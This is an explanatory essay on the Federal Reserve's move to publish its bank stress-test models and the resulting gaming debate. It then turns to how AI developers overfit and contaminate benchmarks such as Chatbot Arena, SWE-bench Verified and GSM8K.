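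The day before the groups sued, the Federal Reserve promised to seek comment on significant changes to the test. The title of its announcement, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024), gives the reason. The groups sued anyway because their deadline for a legal challenge was about to pass, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA joins stress test lawsuit against the Fed* (2024). In March 2025 they asked the court to rule without a trial. In May the court paused the case while the Federal Reserve worked on its new rules, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. The court later extended the pause to 15 October, and ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025) reports that on 1 October both sides asked for more time.

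### What full publication lets a bank calculate

On 24 October 2025 the Board voted 6–1 to put its models out for public comment (GRIP, *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*). It also sought comment on changes to its scenario policy, on the scenarios for the 2026 test and on the models that generate those scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It would have to respond to substantive comments before making such a change (PRIA, *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests*).

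Since 2019, banks had been able to look up projected loss rates for groups of corporate loans and credit cards. With the equations and coefficients, a bank can calculate the projected loss on almost any loan it is thinking of making, in any scenario. It can then compare the result with its own estimate. Suppose that it is choosing between two kinds of loan, that both have a risk weight of 100%, and that each needs capital equal to the 4.5% minimum plus its modelled loss:

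| For every $100 lent | Loan C | Loan D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the scenario, by the official model | $4 | $4 |
| Loss in the scenario, by the bank's own estimate | $4 | $9 |
| Capital required | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| Yearly profit in normal times | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Return on required capital | 11.8% | 16.5% |
| Return if the official model used the bank's estimate | 11.8% | 10.4% |

Borrowers on loan D pay more because they are riskier, but the official model treats the two loans alike. The bank therefore earns more on its capital by making loan D, even though it knows loan D would do far worse in a recession. If the official model were right, the bank would prefer loan C. Barr predicts this kind of shift, with banks moving into assets whose risk the models underestimate.

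The bank might have suspected the model's error before publication, but the risk of guessing wrong and ending up with both riskier loans and a higher capital requirement was some deterrent. How much banks gain from publication therefore depends on how large the models' errors are and how well banks can spot them, which requires better estimates than the official ones.

### The case for publication

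Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has led the changes. Governor Christopher Waller was among the six who voted for the October proposal. Supporters say that a bank should be able to see how the Fed calculates its requirement, that outsiders can find mistakes, and that banks can plan better if they know what to expect.

The fairness argument largely doesn't depend on whether banks game the test. A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on its dividends and bonuses. Until 2025, it could appeal the requirement but could not check the calculation, because it could not see the equations. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, also argued that secrecy made the test less useful for judging how resilient banks are.

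Bowman has stressed correcting errors. When the Board postponed new capital requirements in February 2026, she said that waiting for comments would give it "the opportunity to correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". Banks know things about their business that a model built on industry averages can miss. Suppose a bank earns $6bn a year in investment banking fees and pays its bankers $3bn, much of it in bonuses. If fees halve in a recession and the model keeps pay fixed, the model shows no profit on this business. If pay instead falls by a third, the bank still makes $1bn. A bank that can see the model's equation can point out the mistake and supply the data to correct it.

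Barr agrees that banks will point out such mistakes, but expects them not to mention the ones in their favour. The result would be what he calls a "one-way ratchet", even if every comment is correct. For example, a model might have ten errors, five that each overstate a bank's projected fall in capital by 0.1 percentage points and five that each understate it by the same amount, so the total is right. If banks persuade the Federal Reserve to fix the first five and nobody mentions the others, each fix makes one equation more accurate, but the projected fall is now 0.5 points too low.

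Academics and public interest groups can also comment on the models, and Federal Reserve staff can look for errors that favour banks, so the changes need not favour banks. But an academic who finds such an error gains a publication at best, while a bank with $100bn of risk-weighted assets frees $100m of capital for each tenth of a percentage point cut from its requirement. The Federal Reserve could partly correct for this by publishing, with each year's changes, how many raised projected losses and how many lowered them.

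The banks' most practical argument is about capital planning. With fewer surprises, they could hold a smaller cushion above their requirement and lend more. Barr also expects the cushion to shrink, but regards this as a loss of resilience. The invented bank has a ratio of 12% and a requirement of 8%, which leaves a cushion of $4bn. If more certainty lets it pay $1bn of this to shareholders, it enters the next recession with $1bn less capital, although its requirement has not changed. If it instead uses the $1bn to support $12.5bn of new loans, borrowers benefit, but the cushion still shrinks. Earlier research found that banks managed their capital more tightly as the results became more predictable, so both sides are probably right that the cushion will shrink, though they disagree about how valuable it is.

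### Barr's case against publication

Barr has made the fullest case against the changes. In his October 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he predicted that, besides moving into assets whose risk the models underestimate, banks would window-dress their balance sheets and buy temporary hedges like those of the late 2010s. He also thought the new limits on scenario design would help banks game the test by making the scenario easier to anticipate and leaving less room to test unusual risks.

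The evidence for these predictions varies. Banks bought the earlier hedges without seeing the models, so the new guides for scenario variables may matter more for hedging than the coefficients. Window dressing also requires some idea of the scenario. By contrast, the equations directly help a bank find loans whose losses the models underestimate. But the research on American banks from the years of secrecy mostly found that banks cut lending with high projected losses, and it provides little evidence of how they would behave with full information.

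He also repeated Ben Bernanke's warning of a model monoculture, and predicted that banks would manage risk less well and concentrate their holdings in leniently modelled assets. These two effects can work against each other. A bank that deliberately games the test needs a good model of its own to find loans whose losses the Federal Reserve underestimates, so it has a reason to keep investing in one. At the same time, other banks could save money by adopting the official model and end up holding the same loans without noticing the danger.

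The Board accepted that publication would increase gaming, according to Barr, but did not try to estimate how far gaming would lower capital. This is a serious gap, because the benefits of publication have to outweigh that loss of capital. A full estimate is impossible without knowing where the models are wrong, but the Board could have calculated how much each bank's capital requirement would fall if, for example, it moved 5% of its assets from the loans with the highest projected losses to those with the lowest. For the invented bank, moving $5bn from A to B would cut the buffer by 0.2 points. Some of the fall in projected losses would be real, so the calculation would give a rough upper limit on the effect of gaming through that particular shift.

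Publication is also hard to reverse. If banks exploit the models, the Federal Reserve can stop publishing new ones, but banks will still have the old ones. Barr therefore thought it should have asked whether disclosure was a good idea before publishing the details. His argument weakens as the models change, because the old coefficients become less useful, but the new process requires the Federal Reserve to publish each material change too.

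He expected that process to slow the changes down. Every year, staff would have to publish scenarios and models, then read and answer the comments before they could run the test, and he doubted that there were enough staff for this. The Federal Reserve is more independent than OFHEO was and starts with an annual timetable, so its models won't necessarily stop changing as OFHEO's did. But the Federal Reserve could still put off a useful change if defending that change in public takes too much work.

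### The $115bn and the revenue models

The proposal also changed the models it published. Barr said that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115bn of capital across the tested banks.

He gave several examples of changes that make projected losses smaller. In the new mortgage model, losses no longer vary by region. This matters because a lender loses nothing on a mortgage unless the price of the house falls below the balance of the loan. Suppose that every borrower defaults in two regions where people have borrowed $80,000 against houses worth $100,000. If prices fall by 30% in both regions, the lender loses $10,000 per loan. If they fall by 10% in one and 50% in the other, the average fall is still 30%, but the lender loses nothing in the first region and $30,000 per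 loan in the second, an average of $15,000. A model that uses the average price fall therefore misses a third of the loss. It also treats a bank that lends in the riskier region like one that lends in the safer region, which creates an opportunity for gaming.

Another change assumes that banks need less time to adjust their trading positions under stress, which weakens the market shock. Losses from operational risk, such as fraud and lawsuits, no longer depend on how bad the economy is in the scenario. Barr also objected that the models still left out the accounting standard that makes banks set aside money for expected loan losses earlier, and said this omission resulted in much lower capital.

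Requirements would have fallen by less than $115bn. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America were already at the 2.5% floor after the 2025 test, so smaller projected losses would not have lowered their requirements that year. The figure also leaves out the new models of banks' revenue and expenses, which the Board said would largely offset the other changes.

Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue models use the banking industry's own estimates of expenses and of non-interest income, such as fees. Banks would have an incentive to make these estimates too optimistic. Suppose the other changes cut the invented bank's projected losses by $1bn and the revenue models cut its projected income by the same amount, so its projected fall in capital stays at 3.0 points. If more optimistic estimates later add back $0.4bn of projected income, the fall shrinks to 2.6 points, although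 nothing about the bank has changed.

European banks already have a similar incentive when they project their own losses, and evidence suggests that a minority of them do some strategic modelling. The incentive may be weaker for American banks. If the revenue model uses an industry average, one bank's optimism barely changes its own result and also helps its competitors. Supervisors can also compare banks' past estimates with their actual income, though only a recession would fully test those estimates.

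An offset in the aggregate could also hide large differences between banks. A bank with a big trading book gains a lot from a weaker market shock and might lose little from lower projected fees, while the opposite could be true for a regional lender. Total required capital would not change, but the regional lender would have to hold a larger share of it. Barr also criticised the Board for calculating the effects only for the 2024 and 2025 tests, and for considering the changes separately from other planned reductions in capital requirements. In his March 2026 *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he opposed three further proposals, arguing that they would lower common equity when combined with the stress test changes.

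### The 2026 test, with no capital at stake

After the first round of public comment, the Federal Reserve said on 4 February that the final 2026 scenarios were substantially similar to the October drafts. It made two revisions to the global market shock, to treat similar exposures more consistently and to make the shock more plausible. One round is not much evidence, but it gives no sign that banks persuaded the Federal Reserve to adopt a milder recession.

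Barr had already called the draft scenario one of the less stressful so far, whereas the Federal Reserve later described it as similar in severity to the previous year's. In the draft, unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 scenario but more than in 2014, and house prices fell by more than in 2014 or 2019. These figures aren't enough to establish which description is right, because overall severity also depends on interest rates, the market shock and the models.

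On the same day, the Board kept the existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that took account of public comments. Barr voted against both decisions. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he called the frozen buffers an example of the stagnation he had predicted, and said that several model changes, which the Federal Reserve had described as limited adjustments, had weakened the test. The existing buffers are based on balance sheets from 31 December 2024. If the new ones take effect on 1 October 2027, that data will be 33 months old, a year older than under the usual timetable. So far, this is a single delay during the change to a new system, which is weak evidence that the test has permanently stagnated.

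Governor Lisa Cook supported the freeze partly because it reduced banks' incentive to game the test. Banks had seen the draft scenarios almost ten weeks before the end of the year, when the Federal Reserve would record their balance sheets. In her *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), she warned that such comment periods could give banks "a window to change their answers to score better". For instance, they might temporarily reshuffle their securities to reduce projected losses.

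But the Board announced the freeze five weeks after the balance sheet date, so a bank deciding what to hold in December could not have been sure that the result wouldn't affect its capital. This makes December 2025 a useful period to study. If tested banks bought securities that did well in the draft scenario and sold them in early 2026, while similar untested banks did not, that would be good evidence of window dressing.

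The results came out on 24 June. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, with more than $708bn in projected losses, and all 32 banks stayed above their minimums. The fall in the ratio was the smallest since the 2020 reform, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

In its full announcement, the Federal Reserve attributed the small fall to higher interest income, which more than offset higher loan losses and smaller gains on banks' bonds. Loan losses rose because banks had made more loans and some scenario variables were harsher. Interest rates fell by less than in the previous scenario, which reduced the gains on bonds but raised interest income. The higher interest income also reflected banks' recent performance. This leaves less of the fall to be explained by banks gaming a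 scenario they had seen in advance, although a few banks could easily have rearranged their bonds without it showing in the industry total.

Falling interest rates help a bank with many long-term bonds and hurt one with many floating-rate loans. A bank can also use the published equations to calculate which effect is larger on its own balance sheet and adjust its holdings accordingly. Some adjustments would reduce its real exposure to interest rates, but others would protect it only if rates followed the scenario's path.

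### The final rules and their safeguards

Shortly before the final vote, Bowman highlighted two provisions that came out of the public comments (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, 2026). The Board adopted the rules on 30 September by another 6–1 vote and began taking comments on scenarios (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The two rules largely follow the 2025 proposals (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). One requires annual public comment, sets the models for the 2027 test and adjusts the timetable. The other changes how the Federal Reserve calculates the buffer. Barr again objected that the changes would significantly weaken the test.

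Several features of the new system make gaming harder. The simplest is an earlier jump-off date, which the 2025 proposal moves from 31 December to 30 September. A bank cannot window-dress in response to the draft scenarios if the Federal Reserve records its balance sheet before publishing them. With the proposed date, the 2027 test would use balance sheets from the day the final rules came out. The earlier date does not stop a bank from using the published scenario guides to anticipate the drafts, or from gradually moving into loans whose risk the models understate, since it can hold those loans all year.

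The 2025 proposal also widened the range of possible as-of dates for trading positions. If a temporary hedge costs $10m a month, a bank that wants to be sure of holding it on the as-of date must pay $50m to cover a five-month window and $120m to cover a whole year. A wider window gives the most protection if the Federal Reserve can choose a date that falls before anyone sees the draft shock, because then even a bank willing to pay for the hedge cannot react in time.

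Each year, the Federal Reserve will also apply two global market shocks to every bank with a large trading book, and count the one that causes that bank the larger loss. This limits how much a narrow hedge can improve a bank's result. In the earlier example, a bank holds $10bn of shares and a hedge that pays $5bn only if their price falls by at least 45%. In a shock with a 50% fall, the hedge offsets the entire projected loss of $5bn. If the second shock has a 40% fall, the hedge pays nothing and the bank's projected loss is $4bn. That loss now counts, so the hedge improves the bank's result by $1bn instead of $5bn.

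The bank could still buy a contract that pays out in both shocks. That would cost more and protect it in a wider range of real crises, so more of the improvement in its test result would reflect lower risk. But a portfolio that does well in both shocks may still lose heavily under a different combination of price moves. Counting the worse result also makes the test harsher for these banks unless the Federal Reserve makes the individual shocks milder.

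From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's two latest test results, if it took part in both. The Federal Reserve waited until then so that only models that incorporate public comments would count, which means that the 2026 results will never affect a buffer. It first proposed averaging in April 2025, to make requirements less volatile. With averaging, the yearly change in the part of the buffer that comes from the test is:

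*(This year's projected fall − the projected fall two years ago) / 2*

If results vary randomly around a stable level, the typical difference between two years' results is about the same however far apart the years are, so averaging results from two consecutive years halves the typical yearly change. The Federal Reserve expects all the changes to the tests together to reduce volatility by about 50%, close to this simple case. If results drift instead, with each year's random change building on the last, averaging reduces the typical yearly change by only about 29%.

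Averaging would have replaced Bank of America's one-year jump to 3.4% in 2022 with a buffer of about 2.95% in both 2022 and 2023, which is steadier and probably no less safe. But it would have given Deutsche Bank's American business a buffer of about 11.6% in 2024, well below the 13.9% based on the latest test alone. If the business's risk had really grown, the delay in raising its buffer would have been harmful.

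Averaging spreads the benefit of gaming a test over two years but does not reduce it in the long run. During the changeover, the benefit is larger, because the 2027 result will count in full for the 2027 buffer and by half for the 2028 buffer. If the invented bank used window-dressing to lower its projected fall by 0.8 points in the 2027 test, it would reduce its buffer by $0.8bn in the first year and $0.4bn in the second. Gaming the 2027 test is therefore worth one and a half times as much to a bank as gaming a later one, provided that its buffer stays above the floor. The 2027 test will also be the first to use published models to set capital, so supervisors will not yet have had a chance to learn how banks exploit them.

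### Separating the test from capital, and the end of the suit

Barr preferred to keep the models private and stop using the test to set capital. He would combine a non-binding test with higher minimum requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

This would also have weakened the banks' main legal claim, which was that the models were part of a binding rule because they set capital requirements. If the models no longer did so, the banks would have had a much harder time arguing that the Federal Reserve had to publish them. Supervisors could still have required more capital from a particular bank in exceptional cases, but that looks much more like an individual decision than the annual formula does.

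Barr accepted that his plan would make requirements less sensitive to each bank's risks, but he warned in September 2025 that tying transparent tests to a formula could also make them less tailored, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reported. His plan would rely on supervisors to compensate for that lost sensitivity, and they had been slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank. In February 2026, Cook suggested the smaller step of making exploratory scenarios part of supervision alongside the test that sets capital.

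On 3 December 2026 the banking groups told the Ohio court that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They said that the Federal Reserve now disclosed the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, asked banks for their views and averaged the results over two years, according to CFi.CN's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026). They also asked for further changes to the model of non-interest income, to better reflect how income and expenses move together in investment banking, wealth management and credit card rewards. Barr doubted that the revenue modelling, which includes this model, would keep offsetting the lower projected losses.

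## How AI developers overfit to published and reused benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for measuring AI systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a system and use them during development to decide which version to keep. They can learn what raises their scores, as a bank can when it takes a similar stress test every year. The AI equivalent of gaming a stress test is raising a benchmark score without a matching gain in ability. Researchers call a system *overfitted* when it does better on one set of test questions than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

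Most recent benchmarks measure language models. These AI systems are first trained to continue text from enormous numbers of websites, books and computer programs, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Test questions can influence both stages of training.

### Leaked questions, familiar formats and lucky attempts

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in an AI system's training data. A contaminated model is like a student who has already seen the exam paper. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls contamination nearly inevitable, because developers train on almost all the text they can find. Even a developer that excludes known benchmarks may unknowingly include copies that others have put into new datasets.

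A developer can also train a model for a known test format without using any test items. The developer might write thousands of similar questions, or teach the model to lay out its answers in the way that scores best. Some of this training is useful, because practising many kinds of algebra problem makes a model better at algebra. But a model that practises only the kinds that appear most often in the benchmark may not improve on the rest.

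Finally, a developer can test many versions of a model and report only the best score. Suppose it has 27 equally good versions, each of which would answer 50% of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone moves each version's score up or down by a typical amount, the standard error:

*Standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points*

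If these errors are independent, the luckiest of 27 versions will on average score about two standard errors above the true figure, so the developer can expect to report about 54.5%, or 4.5 points too high. If the developer tested the winning version on 500 new questions, its expected score would be 50%.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess with 500 questions | Expected excess with 5,000 questions |
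|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 27 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |

The excess is usually smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the expected excess from 27 versions halves to about 2.2 points. The versions may also differ in ability. If those differences are as large as the random errors, the top-scoring version will score about 6.3 points above the average version, and half of that lead will reflect greater ability.

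A developer can make a similar choice without building more than one model. To take a programming test, a model needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and controls its work. The research organisation Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on one such test by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A better scaffold may make a model more useful, but comparing two developers' scores means little if each chose the scaffold that suited its own model.

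### Private attempts at a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of picking from many attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one language model's chance of beating another depends on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, a language model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

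*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let a few developers test several versions privately and choose which one to publish. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories in the same period.

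They also tried the practice themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. It received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. A developer could exploit this by publishing only the higher score, which would have moved the model up four places without any improvement. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect real differences.

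Meta's gain is harder to estimate, because Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of its private versions and their simulation results are inconsistent. In one place the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it gives about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, but the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on their opinion of competitors.

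The site also gave developers training data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from requests similar to those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The models had learned something about what the site's visitors like, but a customer with different needs who relied on the leaderboard would overestimate the improvement.

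### How repeated feedback wears out a held-out test set

A developer can overfit even if it never sees the test questions. Machine learning researchers traditionally divide their data into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, which they hold back so that the score reflects general ability. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht say in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that researchers should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of their work. Once researchers use a score to decide what to try next, the statistical guarantee behind the test no longer holds.

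Suppose a held-out test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer writes 101 rules that answer at random. The organiser reports only each rule's total score. By luck, the scores will typically differ from 50% by about 1.8 points. The developer reverses the answers of every rule that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.8%, and then lets the rules vote on each question. The majority vote's expected score is about 64% on this test and 50% on any other. Picking the single luckiest rule would give only about 55.6%. Voting inflates the score more because each rule's score contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines the information from all 101 scores.

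*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors, demonstrates that reusing an ordinary test set can lead to overfitting and proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout as a defence. Developers can access the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each idea a developer submits, Thresholdout compares its scores on the training set and the held-out set. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering.

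In the example, a random rule would score close to 50% on a large training set. With a threshold of six points, and ignoring the noise, fewer than one rule in a hundred would have a held-out score far enough from its training score to trigger a revealing answer. The developer would almost never learn which rules suited the hidden questions by chance, so the vote would have little information to combine. But a developer whose system had memorised the training set would find out, because its training score would be far above its held-out score.

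Limiting feedback slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so doubling the set allows about four times as many. The method also needs an organiser who controls the questions, so it can't protect a published benchmark, which a developer can download and run as often as it likes.

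### Why the older benchmarks held up

By 2019 researchers had reused the most popular image benchmarks for almost a decade, and many expected to find serious overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which measure how well a system can name what is in a picture. They took new images from the same sources as the originals, followed the same labelling instructions, and tested systems from about ten years of research.

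Every system did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Such a drop can have three causes:

*Drop in accuracy = tuning to the old test + harder new images + chance*

Chance could not explain it, since 10,000 new ImageNet images give a margin of error of at most one point. To separate the other two causes, the researchers compared older systems with newer ones. If developers had been tuning their systems to the old images, the newest systems should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Instead they tended to lose less:

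| | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: best system on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| *Improvement* | *26.4 points* | *28.2 points* |
| CIFAR-10: an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10: best system on the old test | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| *Improvement* | *9.9 points* | *18.0 points* |

The ranking of the systems hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level on ImageNet. Their comparison is good at detecting overfitting that grows over time, but it would not reveal a fixed amount shared by all the systems, much as the stable ranking of bank stress test results from 2012 to 2014 could not show whether the general level of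 projected losses was right.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) by studying more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Competitors could repeatedly check their progress on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. The researchers compared the two sets of results and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), some people who had worried about reuse were "deeply surprised".

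The theory correctly describes how much a developer could exploit the feedback, but most developers were trying ideas that might help with any picture, not submitting random rules and counting votes. ImageNet's 1,000 categories may also have protected it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many categories. Its own analysis of developers' automatic searches for a system's best settings found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of the searches and some harm in the rest.

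Hardt, who worked on both Thresholdout and the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. The summary of his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the old arrangement, in which developers could do anything they liked with the training set and used the test set to rank the results. The 2019 studies show that this arrangement still worked despite heavy reuse of the test set. They provide much less evidence about what happens when test questions get into the training data, which is the main worry with language models.

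### Contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of AI models' programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a problem that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works.

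OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. It found one problem that raises scores and another that lowers them.

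OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task had not mentioned. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

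These flaws lower the score of a model that has no inside knowledge of the tasks. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where it was most likely to find errors. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. If those 82 were all impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score at most 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best model at the time.

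OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the official solution, and a separate AI judge checked that its questions didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact task details for at least some problems. The public software projects are a common source of training data, so this doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained on the benchmark.

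The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had appeared around a certain version of the software. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in half a year. But OpenAI did not show that memory explained all of them, and a good programmer may sometimes guess what a test requires.

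Contamination and faulty tests need different remedies. Correcting a faulty test doesn't remove a model's memory of the solution, and a new set of secret tasks can have as many faulty tests as the old one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could recite a complete solution. The audit did not establish how many points contamination had added to each model's score, or therefore whether it had changed the models' order.

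### Whether rankings of language models survive on new questions

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined that question for four older benchmarks by comparing how 47 public models answered the original questions and paraphrased versions. A model with the necessary skill should do about equally well on both, after allowing for any change in difficulty, while one that has memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases.

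They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After adjustment, these models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no such gap. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the most heavily contaminated type of model fell 17 places when the researchers ranked it on paraphrased questions.

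The public models' ranks barely changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With entirely new questions of the same kind, the correlation was 0.972. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had benefited more than its peers. In a simulation, the ranking did not change much until half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

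This supports the 2019 findings for only part of the problem. The models are from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which developers have long since replaced. A developer can also defeat the method by training on paraphrases. The comparison cannot detect contamination that all models share equally, because equal gains leave their order unchanged. The paper's own comparison of public models therefore does not establish the first half of its title, which rests on earlier research.

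A shared error matters little to a customer who only needs to know which of two models is better, but it can mislead a developer deciding whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, because that decision depends on the level of the score. OpenAI tracks progress in programming as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, so a misleading score on SWE-bench Verified mattered for safety as well as marketing.

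A comparison from May 2026 also supports the stability of rankings. *GIM* (2026) introduces a benchmark with a public part and a private part that no model could plausibly have trained on. Across 47 model configurations, ability scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public questions. This is stronger evidence than a paraphrase test because the private questions were never available to memorise. But the benchmark was new, so its public questions had probably had little time to spread into training data, and the same comparison two years later would be a harder test.

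The most troubling evidence so far comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tested four recent *base models* (models that have completed only the first stage of training) on 20 benchmarks. After a model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it produced other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the official answer.

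Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. It sometimes wrote out several problems in their original order, and it even reproduced a misspelling of "example". Paraphrases and general skill can't explain that. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
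|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The rule is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely too low as an estimate of its programming ability. But ERNIE would lose its lead to Hy3 even if only about 35% of the points that each model earned on leaked questions were undeserved. These results show that a ranking can fail when one developer's training data contains far more of the test than its competitors' data, though four models are too few to show how common such large differences are.

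The study's evidence on finished models is less clear. It tested two of them on 89 programming tasks and then on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which was still the higher of the two. The drops could be due to training aimed at the original tasks or to the modified tasks being harder, as with the new ImageNet pictures.

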